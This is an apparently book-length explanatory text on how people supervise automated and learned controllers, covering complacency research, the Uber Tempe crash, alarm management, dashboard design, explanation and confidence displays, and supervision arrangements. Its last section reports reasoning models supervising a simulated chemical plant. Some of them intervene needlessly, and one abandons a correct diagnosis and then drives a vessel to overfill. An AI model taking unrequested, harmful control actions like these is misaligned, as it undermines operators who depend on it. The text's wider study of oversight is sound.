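Having other work to do can also make people worse at monitoring. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and the researchers measured how well participants noticed malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

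After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. The researchers called this complacency, a form of over-reliance. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

That last result is more encouraging for supervision than Bainbridge's half-hour limit, although the sessions lasted only half an hour. It supports giving the packing arm's supervisor no other duties, at least for short periods such as a trial of a new controller. In daily production, paying someone only to watch an arm that almost never fails looks wasteful, so managers will be tempted to have the supervisor fetch cartons or run a second machine as well.

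The evidence from cars is also less consistent than the idea of complacency suggests. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed on both drivers' mental workload and how often they look away from the road.

### Why automation leaves people the hardest tasks

Bainbridge's paper argues, using process plants and some examples from aircraft, that supervision is harder than it looks. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

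Taking over requires skills that fade without use, particularly judging when and how far to adjust a control. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. If nobody has set the steam heater's valve by hand for a year, the operator who takes over may open it too far, then close it too far. The fault that forced the takeover may also call for unusual actions, which require more skill than usual from an operator who is out of practice.

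Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

Bainbridge calls monitoring a controller "an impossible task" for the operator. Companies install a controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check that it is working properly. A computer can weigh more factors and decide faster than any person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

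An automatic alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without paying attention to them. Good control can also hide a fault. If a controller opens the steam valve slightly wider each week as deposits build up, the temperature stays correct and the operator sees nothing wrong until the valve can't open any further.

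Part of Bainbridge's argument fits learned controllers less well, because it concerns decisions that engineers can fully specify, where the computer is clearly better than the operator. Nobody has given the packing controller a specification of what a bag looks like, and any operator can tell a bag from a glove. A person may therefore judge some commands better than the controller does, but only if they are looking at the right moment.

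Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Automatic systems should also fail in obvious ways. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

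### Does more automation make people worse at taking over?

Researchers have since tested part of this argument. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse. They also had less situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what the system was doing. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

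The meta-analysis reported these relationships as rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The correlation between more automation and performance was 0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown. The correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The packing controller is well beyond the boundary between these two types, because it selects every action and carries it out.

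The combined results did not support a safe middle level of automation, since each increase seemed to add some risk. One of the 18 experiments, by Endsley and Kiris in 1995, had suggested that medium levels were best for keeping people aware and able to take over.

Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal situations, which may be the experiment most like the packing arm. In the meta-analysis, work by the same researchers showed both the largest benefits in routine situations and the greatest loss of situation awareness.

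These correlations don't show how many errors people miss. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by whether they differed significantly, so it shows the direction of an effect but not its size in seconds or accidents. All but four of the experiments used students as participants.

The main counter-evidence comes from licensed nuclear operating crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope power plant simulator for Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, although it was predicted to fall, and the predicted loss of performance when something failed did not appear. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning question how well simple models predict what happens in complex workplaces, an opinion they formed over twenty years of realistic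 simulator studies.

Wickens and colleagues object that the automation never failed in this test. It guided crews through a procedure, and the failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. More help from a working assistant could easily improve the response to a broken valve. They also argue that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. With only eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop.

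The objection about the valve is the most important one. The nuclear study is good evidence that automation need not leave trained crews helpless when equipment breaks, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a wrong command from the automation, which is what the packing arm's supervisor has to do. The same caution applies to Balfe's *Impact of Automation*, another study in a complex control environment, where perceived workload fell with more automation, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. A lighter workload may leave more attention for catching errors, but it doesn't show that people catch them.

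### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, but the street was lit. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator:

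| Time before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
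| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages when the operator takes over | Starts to steer |
| Impact, at 39 mph | | Brakes 0.7 s later |

The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

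Uber had added the one-second suppression of braking because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert the operator when the second began. When the second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the car was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In the 36% example, this error would belong to the 4% that the operator has enough time to catch but doesn't.

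The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where the phone lay, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

This case is evidence about the limits of attention as well as one operator's misconduct. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, but it also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency and blamed Uber for not guarding against it. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. Its supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars, though their occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. Those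 checks show that she was not the only one, but they can't show how common the problem was because they usually followed a report of a possible violation.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the same operator that automated driving was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If a similar alert had sounded when the system first detected the pedestrian, the same response time would have left her 2.6 seconds to stop the car, and NTSB calculated that it needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 miles an hour. But the system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a three-second response. An alert can make up for an operator's inattention only if the machine detects the problem early enough, and a controller that has misjudged a scene may not do so in time.

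The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 10 miles an hour in the other three. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's braking on, dropped the one-second suppression and put two people in each car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

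### Errors that people did catch

Operators can prevent harm. In another Uber test car, the operator took over when an oncoming vehicle entered the lane, and swerved to avoid it, hitting a parked car. The crew of the Lion Air flight before the fatal one also saved their aircraft, but Boeing was wrong to assume every crew would.

The pilots had more than one chance to catch the error because the aircraft repeated its unwanted movement. At the Japanese chemical plant, the process changed slowly enough that operators could make a phone call before stopping the AI. The Uber operator had only a moment to react, but an oncoming car is easy to notice. An unwanted swing by the packing arm may happen only once, look like a normal pick at first and end within half a second.

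Accident reports also make operators look worse than they are, because a successful catch usually leaves no accident to investigate. To calculate a catch rate, a factory has to count both the errors operators caught and the ones they missed. Operators of Uber's test cars could record part of this after taking over, by pressing one of two icons on a tablet to mark whether the situation had been potentially hazardous.

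A factory could also measure the rate directly. Engineers could make the arm start a wrong but harmless movement at random times over several months, with nobody in the cell, and record whether the operator stopped it in time. If operators stopped 36 of 100 such movements, the true rate under those conditions would probably be between 27% and 46%.

Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate, so engineers who run such tests should tell operators that some errors will be deliberate. But operators who expect a test will watch more closely than usual, so the test will probably overestimate how often they catch errors in time.

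## What should the operator's dashboard show?

A dashboard helps an operator catch an error only if it shows the useful information while there is still time to act. It can show that a steam valve is opening slightly wider every week, or that the arm is about to pick up a glove, but it won't help with a half-metre swing that lasts a third of a second.

### Eight items for the packing arm

In the earlier example, the packing arm makes 360 picks an hour, or one every ten seconds. Its dashboard could have eight items, each tied to a decision that someone beside the cell has to make:

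| Item | What the operator sees | Decision it supports | When it must appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active mode | The current mode and what caused the last change | Whether it is safe to approach | Before anyone opens the gate |
| Who or what is in control | Learned controller, backup controller, a named technician or nobody | Whether to act or leave it to someone else | As soon as control changes, and several seconds before a planned handover |
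| Next action and its reason | The chosen bag outlined on the camera image, with the planned path | Whether to veto the pick | About five seconds before the arm reaches for the bag |
| Distance to each limit | Time left at the present rate, and how often the limiter has stepped in | Whether to slow the line or call an engineer | Minutes or hours ahead |
| Sensor disagreement | Which readings differ, and by how much | Whether to keep running, and what to check | Before the start, then before the controller acts on a doubtful reading |
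| Confidence | A warning when the chance of a correct pick is low | Which picks deserve a closer look | Together with the next action |
| Model version | The approved version, or a warning that the installed one differs | Whether to start production | Before the start |
| Stop and takeover | A physical stop button, and a takeover control that lists any unmet condition | Whether to stop the arm or move it by hand | Always |

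The five seconds leave room for responses slower than the three-second average in the driving experiments. A model that computes one second of joint targets at a time can't supply a plan five seconds ahead. Engineers would have to add a step that uses the camera on the cell's frame to choose the next bag while the arm is still packing the current one. This is a good reason to decide what the operator needs to see before choosing the controller.

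The distance to a limit is easier to use when the dashboard shows it as a time. A heater 20 degrees below its limit could reach it in 20 minutes or 20 seconds, depending on how fast it is warming up. The arm usually reaches its limits too quickly for a person to react, so the limiter deals with each case and the dashboard shows the trend in how often it steps in. If the limiter normally steps in twice a shift and has done so 15 times since morning, something has changed.

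The takeover control should also help people get the machine out of trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a mobile robot and could redirect it with waypoints. Novices intervened early, while more experienced people waited until the robot ran into obstacles. Experts then guided it away, but novices and intermediates often placed their waypoints badly and caused detours. An early warning alone would not have fixed the poor placement. For the packing arm, the takeover screen could show a clear path back to a resting position.

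*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a working interface with several of these items. The operator watches the robot's joints move in a 3D model, rehearses a planned path there before the robot follows it, and sees video from the end of the arm. Live plots show forces and tightening torque. The operator approves each step before the next begins and can take over by hand. The researchers tried the system with misaligned parts, a wrong bolt position and a broken bolt driver, and report better fault detection and awareness. However, they simulated the position errors. Step-by-step approval also suits occasional maintenance better than a pick every ten seconds.

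### What to keep in the record instead

An investigator wants every image, joint target, raw confidence score, sensor reading and limiter action, all timestamped by the same clock. This is far more than an operator can use, and putting it on the live screen would make the few items that need a decision hard to find.

The record should also include what the screen displayed, when it displayed it, and every button the operator pressed. Suppose the arm grasps a sleeve and the log shows that sensors disagreed two seconds earlier. Without a record of the screen, nobody can tell whether the operator ignored a warning or never received one.

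HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that every alarm should have a defined response and that the operator should have enough time to carry it out. The same principle works for the whole dashboard, so an item with no defined response belongs in the record instead.

### Alarms and the Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The control panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process, and in the five hours before the explosion there were so many alarms that operators responded less effectively. The plant also had poor maintenance and a modification that nobody had assessed properly, and staff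 tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

The valve would have stayed shut even with fewer alarms, but an overview showing its indicated position beside the flow on either side of it could have exposed the contradiction. This is a reason to display sensor disagreement as a separate item. A long list of alarms doesn't show that two of them contradict each other. The Lion Air aircraft's two sensors also disagreed before the first unwanted movement.

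IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineering body, collects targets from the main alarm standards:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms at each operator console, in steady operation | About one every ten minutes |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | Ten |
| Time in an alarm flood, which starts above ten alarms in ten minutes and ends below five | Under 1% |
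| Share of alarms by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

A target of one alarm every ten minutes gives an operator time to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. Real plants can far exceed such targets. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso site where operators dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day, and where investigators of one incident counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, compared with the 72 that the target would allow.

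The IChemE Safety Centre warns that these figures suit large plants with central control rooms and that others must adapt them. The targets come partly from *Alarm Systems*, a guide by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, which has since published a fourth edition (2024). For the packing cell, one alarm every ten minutes would mean 48 in an eight-hour shift, about two of them high priority. The target applies to the whole console, so an operator who supervises ten arms can accept only about five alarms a shift from each.

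An alarm's priority should depend on how bad the outcome could be and how soon someone must act. A fault in the bin scanner deserves high priority even though the arm has already stopped, because someone may be about to reach in. A rise in limiter interventions deserves medium priority, and a short stack of cartons deserves low priority. If a broken camera cable sets off five other alarms, the dashboard should group them under the cable alarm. A gap between the values that switch an alarm on and off keeps it from sounding repeatedly when a reading hovers around the threshold.

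Some experimental evidence supports prioritising alarms. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Prioritised alarms made little difference in two quieter scenarios. In the third, operators received a flood of alarms while a reactor was at risk of overheating, and the group with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than the group without them (p = 0.034). That single result is weak evidence because the study compared the two groups on 31 measures, but it is consistent with the Milford Haven case, where the alarm system failed people during the emergency.

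### Why an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms

Suppose engineers add a fault detector to the packing arm. It catches 99% of unwanted commands and gives a false alarm on only 1% of normal picks. In a 2,000-hour working year, the arm makes 720,000 picks, and 72 of them contain an unwanted command. The detector then raises

0.99 × 72 ≈ 71 true alarms and 0.01 × 719,928 ≈ 7,199 false ones.

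About 99% of the detector's alarms are false, because normal picks outnumber bad ones by 10,000 to one. An operator would get about 29 false alarms in every eight-hour shift and a true one every three or four shifts. At one alarm every 17 minutes, the detector would meet the industry target for alarm rates, but operators would still learn to ignore it.

Catching the last 1% of faults would add less than one true alarm a year. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

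| False alarms among normal picks | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71 | 7,199 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 71 | 720 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 71 | 72 | 50% |

A buyer therefore learns very little from the claim "99% accurate". A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of these picks. A buyer learns more by asking the supplier how many false alarms to expect in a shift. If the answer is 29, the detector could still slow the arm briefly or mark picks for later review without sounding an alarm.

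CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error. Even a good alarm has limited value as protection. HSE's *Control systems* estimates that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or at best one time in a hundred with exceptional care. At one in ten, the operator would mishandle about seven of the 71 true alarms, even if every alarm came early enough.

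### Do reasons help people catch errors?

The Machinery Regulation will require some machines to communicate what they plan to do and why. Many designers expect these reasons to help operators spot mistakes, but the evidence is mixed and depends heavily on what counts as a reason.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) provides some of the best support for showing operators more information about the agent. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended two plans for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of information about the agent, which was wrong in three of every eight missions. With more information, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, and neither their workload nor their response time rose.

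Displays of this kind often show the automation's goal, then its rationale, then the outcome it predicts. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* sets out this three-level scheme and cites reviews that link more transparency with more accurate use of automation.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies where explanations helped people, the AI alone would have done better still. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help about 75%. Bansal's team therefore tested 1,626 people on tasks where people and AI were about equally good. In judging beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which is no real difference.

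The overall figure combines two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and, on two of the three tasks, less accurate when it was wrong. On the third task, book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious to people. Those participants could also learn to be cautious, because the AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews and they were told after every answer whether it was right. An operator who sees one bad pick in 10,000 has little chance to learn the same caution, even if the mistake is as obvious as confusing a glove with a bag.

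The difference between these results can be explained by whether people knew something the AI didn't. In the vehicle experiment, the agent's plans were wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. A participant who had that information could see what was missing from the agent's reasoning. In the review tasks, people and AI read the same text, so the explanation mostly gave people a reason to agree. The packing arm's operator is usually in the same position as those reviewers, looking at the same bin as the camera. Reasons would be more useful when the operator knows that a new supplier's bags have arrived.

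Newer experiments also suggest that explanations can persuade people without helping them judge whether an answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of answers that people judged correct but that were wrong. It tested 25 people in each condition. Both the AI's reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer led people to accept more answers. False trust was lowest when people saw points for and against the answer.

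Eye tracking offers a possible reason. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who saw explanations spent more time looking at them and less time looking at the shift plan they were supposed to check. They liked the explanations, but accepted as much advice as before and were no more confident in their decisions. On the packing arm's dashboard, a paragraph of text beside the camera image could similarly draw the operator's eyes away from the glove.

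Studies of robots and control rooms often measure outcomes such as trust and workload rather than whether people catch errors. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted it more, which would be a problem if the explanations were wrong. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers displays for supervising autonomous ships from shore, concludes that transparency does not always lead operators to trust the system appropriately. It proposes adjusting the detail and timing of explanations to the risk and the operator's state. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI advice improved performance and reduced workload in a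 plant simulator, but that operators' awareness of the situation might fall as they came to depend on the advice.

For the packing arm, the best "reason" is probably a picture of the chosen object in outline, with the second most likely interpretation beside it if the two are close in probability. "Bag 60%, glove 35%" gives the operator something to check in the bin. Bansal and colleagues tried a similar design, which showed the argument for the other answer only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

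### A plausible reason may not be the cause

Suppose the dashboard displays "Picking the nearest bag", and a separate language model wrote that sentence based on the image. The model would probably have written the same thing if the controller had responded to a reflection next to the bag, because the sentence only describes what a sensible controller might have done. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) lists this among the risks of explanations from language models, which may not reflect the robot's internal reasoning. Using one model to generate both the sentence and the movement would not guarantee a match either, because the model could still use different internal computations for the words and the joint targets.

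Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the image while the motors are off. If erasing only the reflection changes the command, the reflection was part of the cause and the stated reason left it out. If they move the bag and the command still sends the arm to the old spot, the stated reason was wrong. Passing these tests supports the explanation only for images like the ones tested, which is one reason CISA's doubts about explanation tools for industrial control are reasonable.

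A dashboard can show what the arm will do more reliably than it can show why. It can calculate the planned path from the commands, and the safety controller can stop the arm if it leaves that path. An operator who sees the path end at a glove can veto the pick without knowing what caused the network's error.

The arm's movement can also show what it is about to do. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* notes that people understand a robot better from embodied explanations than from verbal ones. The packing arm could hover over the chosen bag for a second before gripping it, although adding a second to a ten-second cycle would cut output by about 9%.

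### Confidence has to match results

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the controller is right. Of 1,000 picks marked 99%, about 990 should succeed. If only 940 do, there will be 60 errors, about six times as many as the operator would expect from the display.

Neural networks often give poorly calibrated scores. Bansal and colleagues found this problem in their text classifier, even though its predictions were accurate. They corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which compares raw scores with actual results on separate examples and fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. The packing arm would need the same correction, and a new one after any change in the bags, the lighting or the model. High figures also take time to check. Supporting a claim of 99.99% with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 picks without an error, or 83 hours of running.

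To be useful, the confidence score has to be calibrated and also separate good picks from bad ones. If one pick in 10,000 goes wrong, a display that always reads 99.99% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator decide which pick to check. In the beer-review task, the AI made eight mistakes in 50 reviews, and seven were among the 25 reviews where it was less confident. That is good separation, but someone who checked only those 25 would miss the eighth mistake. For the packing arm, checking the less confident half would mean inspecting 180 picks an hour.

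Experiments give designers little reason to rely on uncertainty displays. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that transparency improved accuracy but confidence information did not. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that adding uncertainty to an interface did not further raise operators' trust, though an uncertainty display should not necessarily increase trust. Bansal and colleagues' participants did well with confidence scores, but no group received the advice without them, so the scores may not be the reason.

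A confidence percentage that changes every ten seconds would mostly distract the operator. The packing arm's dashboard could hide the percentage until it drops below a set level, then show it and highlight the doubtful object. The arm could stay still until someone has looked at the object.

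## When should a person approve, watch or be called?

If the packing arm waits for someone to check a doubtful pick, that person is approving it. For the other picks, a person could watch with a hand near the stop button, or do other work until the arm calls. The right arrangement depends on how much time there is, how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how often the machine makes a decision.

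| | Approval | Veto | On call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | The machine can wait for an answer | A person can stop the action before it does harm | The machine can stay safe alone until someone comes |
| Severity of an error | High | Moderate, with a limiter for anything worse | Low, because nobody may see the error begin |
| Reversibility | Poor, as when a valve releases a chemical | Good if someone stops the action early | Good, or the machine prevents the harm itself |
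| Frequency of decisions | A few an hour | Many, over a short period | Many, with rare exceptions that need a person |
| If the person does nothing | The machine doesn't act | The machine carries on | The machine stays in its safe state |

The last row matters most when a supervisor falls ill or walks away. A machine that needs approval then stands still, while one under veto supervision keeps running unwatched. Veto therefore suits short periods of close attention, such as the first trials of a new controller in an empty cell. If an error can do harm within a second, none of the three kinds of supervision is fast enough, and a limiter has to prevent the harm.

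Approval is a weaker check when decisions are frequent. An operator who approved each of the packing arm's 360 picks an hour would see an error only about once every 28 hours, and by then would probably be pressing the button out of habit.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, make similar choices for infrastructure such as power grids. They want a person to approve high-consequence actions, such as restoring service after a failure, and accept supervision with an override for steady operation. They leave balancing electrical loads within milliseconds to machines. They also describe a role in which people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds in advance, and they expect one system to combine several arrangements. Their scheme is based on standards and crisis research rather than measured error rates, but the idea of combining arrangements applies well to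 machinery. A person could approve each restart of the packing arm after an unwanted movement, watch its first trials and be on call during production.

### Approval in a bolting robot

The bolting robot that Pagliara and colleagues built is a good candidate for having a person approve each step, because it works slowly and a badly tightened pipe joint can fail later. The job has six steps: the robot approaches the bolt, locates it, fits the tool over it, tightens it, turns back slightly to free the tool, and withdraws. After each step, it waits while the operator checks the result and decides whether to go on, repeat the step or take over by hand.

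This kind of approval keeps an error from carrying into the next step, but it can't prevent the error itself, because the operator checks each step only after it is done. It also catches only what the operator can see. Here that was mainly a torque reading and a camera picture, so a joint with a defect that neither shows would still pass.

In one trial, the researchers gave the robot a bolt position that was 4.3 centimetres off and assumed that the operator had approved it by mistake. The operator could still stop the robot after approval, and did so after noticing the error on camera while the tool was moving in, then finished the step by hand. Since the researchers scripted the missed error, the trial can't show how often people would miss one.

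The robot's arm yields when it meets resistance, which made that second chance safer. In tests with a misaligned tool, the peak contact force averaged 50 newtons when the arm could yield and 163 newtons when it was rigid. The rigid arm triggered a safety stop in all 20 attempts, while the yielding arm triggered none.

### On-call supervision of mobile machines

From 20 January 2027, Section 3.2.4 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets conditions for on-call supervision. It covers only autonomous mobile machines, such as a driverless truck that brings cartons to the packing cell. Annex III describes the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance", so the law doesn't require anyone to watch the truck all the time.

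The supervisor's few commands (stop, start, and move to a safe position and state) may work only while the supervisor can see the truck's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the truck's protective devices are operational. The truck must send the supervisor enough information for a complete and accurate view of its operation. It must also alert the supervisor to current or impending situations that are dangerous or unforeseen and need intervention. The truck must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

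The condition about seeing the truck, read literally, also applies to the stop command. A failed camera would then disable the remote stop when the supervisor might badly need it. A manufacturer can avoid this by making the truck stop automatically whenever the picture fails.

The truck's control system has to perform the safety functions without depending on the supervisor, even while it follows a remote order. The truck must also work in an enclosed and protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. So if the supervisor orders a start while someone is standing in front of the truck, it should not move.

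A supervisory function can be active without anyone paying attention, because the screen and the radio link can work when nobody is there. Section 3.2.4 also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

### One supervisor for ten machines

Suppose one supervisor is on call for ten machines. Each machine calls once every two hours on average, and the average call takes six minutes. That makes five calls and 30 minutes of work an hour, so the supervisor is busy half the time.

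This looks like a comfortable margin, but the calls come at random, and half of them arrive while the supervisor is busy with another machine. If λ is the number of calls an hour, μ the number the supervisor could handle in an hour of continuous work, and ρ = λ/μ the share of time spent busy, the mean wait in a simple queue is

*W* = ρ/(μ − λ) = 0.5/(10 − 5) = 0.1 hours, or six minutes.

On average, a problem lasts 12 minutes from the call to the end of the repair, and about one call in five waits more than ten minutes before anyone looks at it.

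The formula somewhat overestimates the wait, because a machine that is already waiting can't call again. With that correction, the mean wait is about four minutes. Increasing the number of machines from ten to 15 would roughly double it, to about eight minutes. Waits are longer when a shared cause stops several machines at once. If a brief power cut stops all ten, the last one waits about 54 minutes.

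Each machine must therefore be able to reach a safe state on its own and stay there until someone comes. The packing arm can stand still for an hour. A steam heater that will reach its temperature limit in 20 minutes needs an automatic steam shutoff, because the supervisor may be dealing with three other calls.

The published figures on shared supervision are mostly estimates. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn with occasional human help, uses trials with a single robot to estimate that ten robots would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages do not show how many alerts could come at once or how long the waits could be.

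Simulations of hospital delivery robots include the time robots wait for staff to load and receive goods. In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), two robots waited an average of 1.86 or 2.80 minutes for help, depending on the rule that assigned their jobs. Every robot fleet tested had more late deliveries than staff working without robots. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) points out that the minutes robots save overstate the relief to staff, since calls can come when other duties are due. A factory that counts only the supervisor's busy minutes would also miss the effect of badly timed calls.

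### When should the machine call?

A machine that handles more problems itself will call a person less often, but it may start intervening when nothing needs fixing. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested this on a simulated chemical plant. The supervisors were reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

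Conventional controllers ran the plant, and the models had no direct access to the valves. A model could change the controllers' targets, switch on extra control loops that engineers had prepared, start an approved procedure such as a production cut, do nothing, or shut the plant down. It made a decision when an alarm sounded or two hours had passed. Software checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for changes to targets or loops, simulated the next six hours.

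Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times with different sensor noise, so each supervisor had 39 runs of 48 simulated hours. In 15 runs, the right decision was to leave the plant alone. In another 15, the basic controllers alone would let the pressure rise until the plant tripped (shut down automatically). The remaining nine involved a change of product grade. For comparison, Alhazmi tested the full set of conventional control loops and a script with nine rules for responding to alarms, which had the same information and options as the models.

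| Supervisor | Runs without a trip (of 39) | Needless interventions (of 15) | Correct final diagnosis (of 39) | Mean production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic control only | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| None, full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine alarm rules | 39 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
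| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

The rules prevented trips as well as the best models did and interfered less often. The models were much better at naming the cause of a problem, which would help a person who had to take over. But they did not always keep to a correct diagnosis. In one run, GLM-5.2 identified the fault, replaced that diagnosis with a wrong one half an hour later, and adjusted the plant accordingly until a vessel overfilled.

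Another trip is a clear case of spurious actuation. The basic controllers could handle the variation in the plant's feed, and the pressure was near normal, but GLM-5.2 made five changes anyway. Each was acceptable by itself, but together they caused slow swings in the liquid levels, and a vessel ran empty 16.5 hours into the run. The software check missed this because it examined each change separately and covered only the next six hours.

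These results may understate how often the rules intervene needlessly. In a wider set of 64 scenarios, which Alhazmi did not run with the models, the rules intervened needlessly in 78 of 135 runs, while full conventional control never did.

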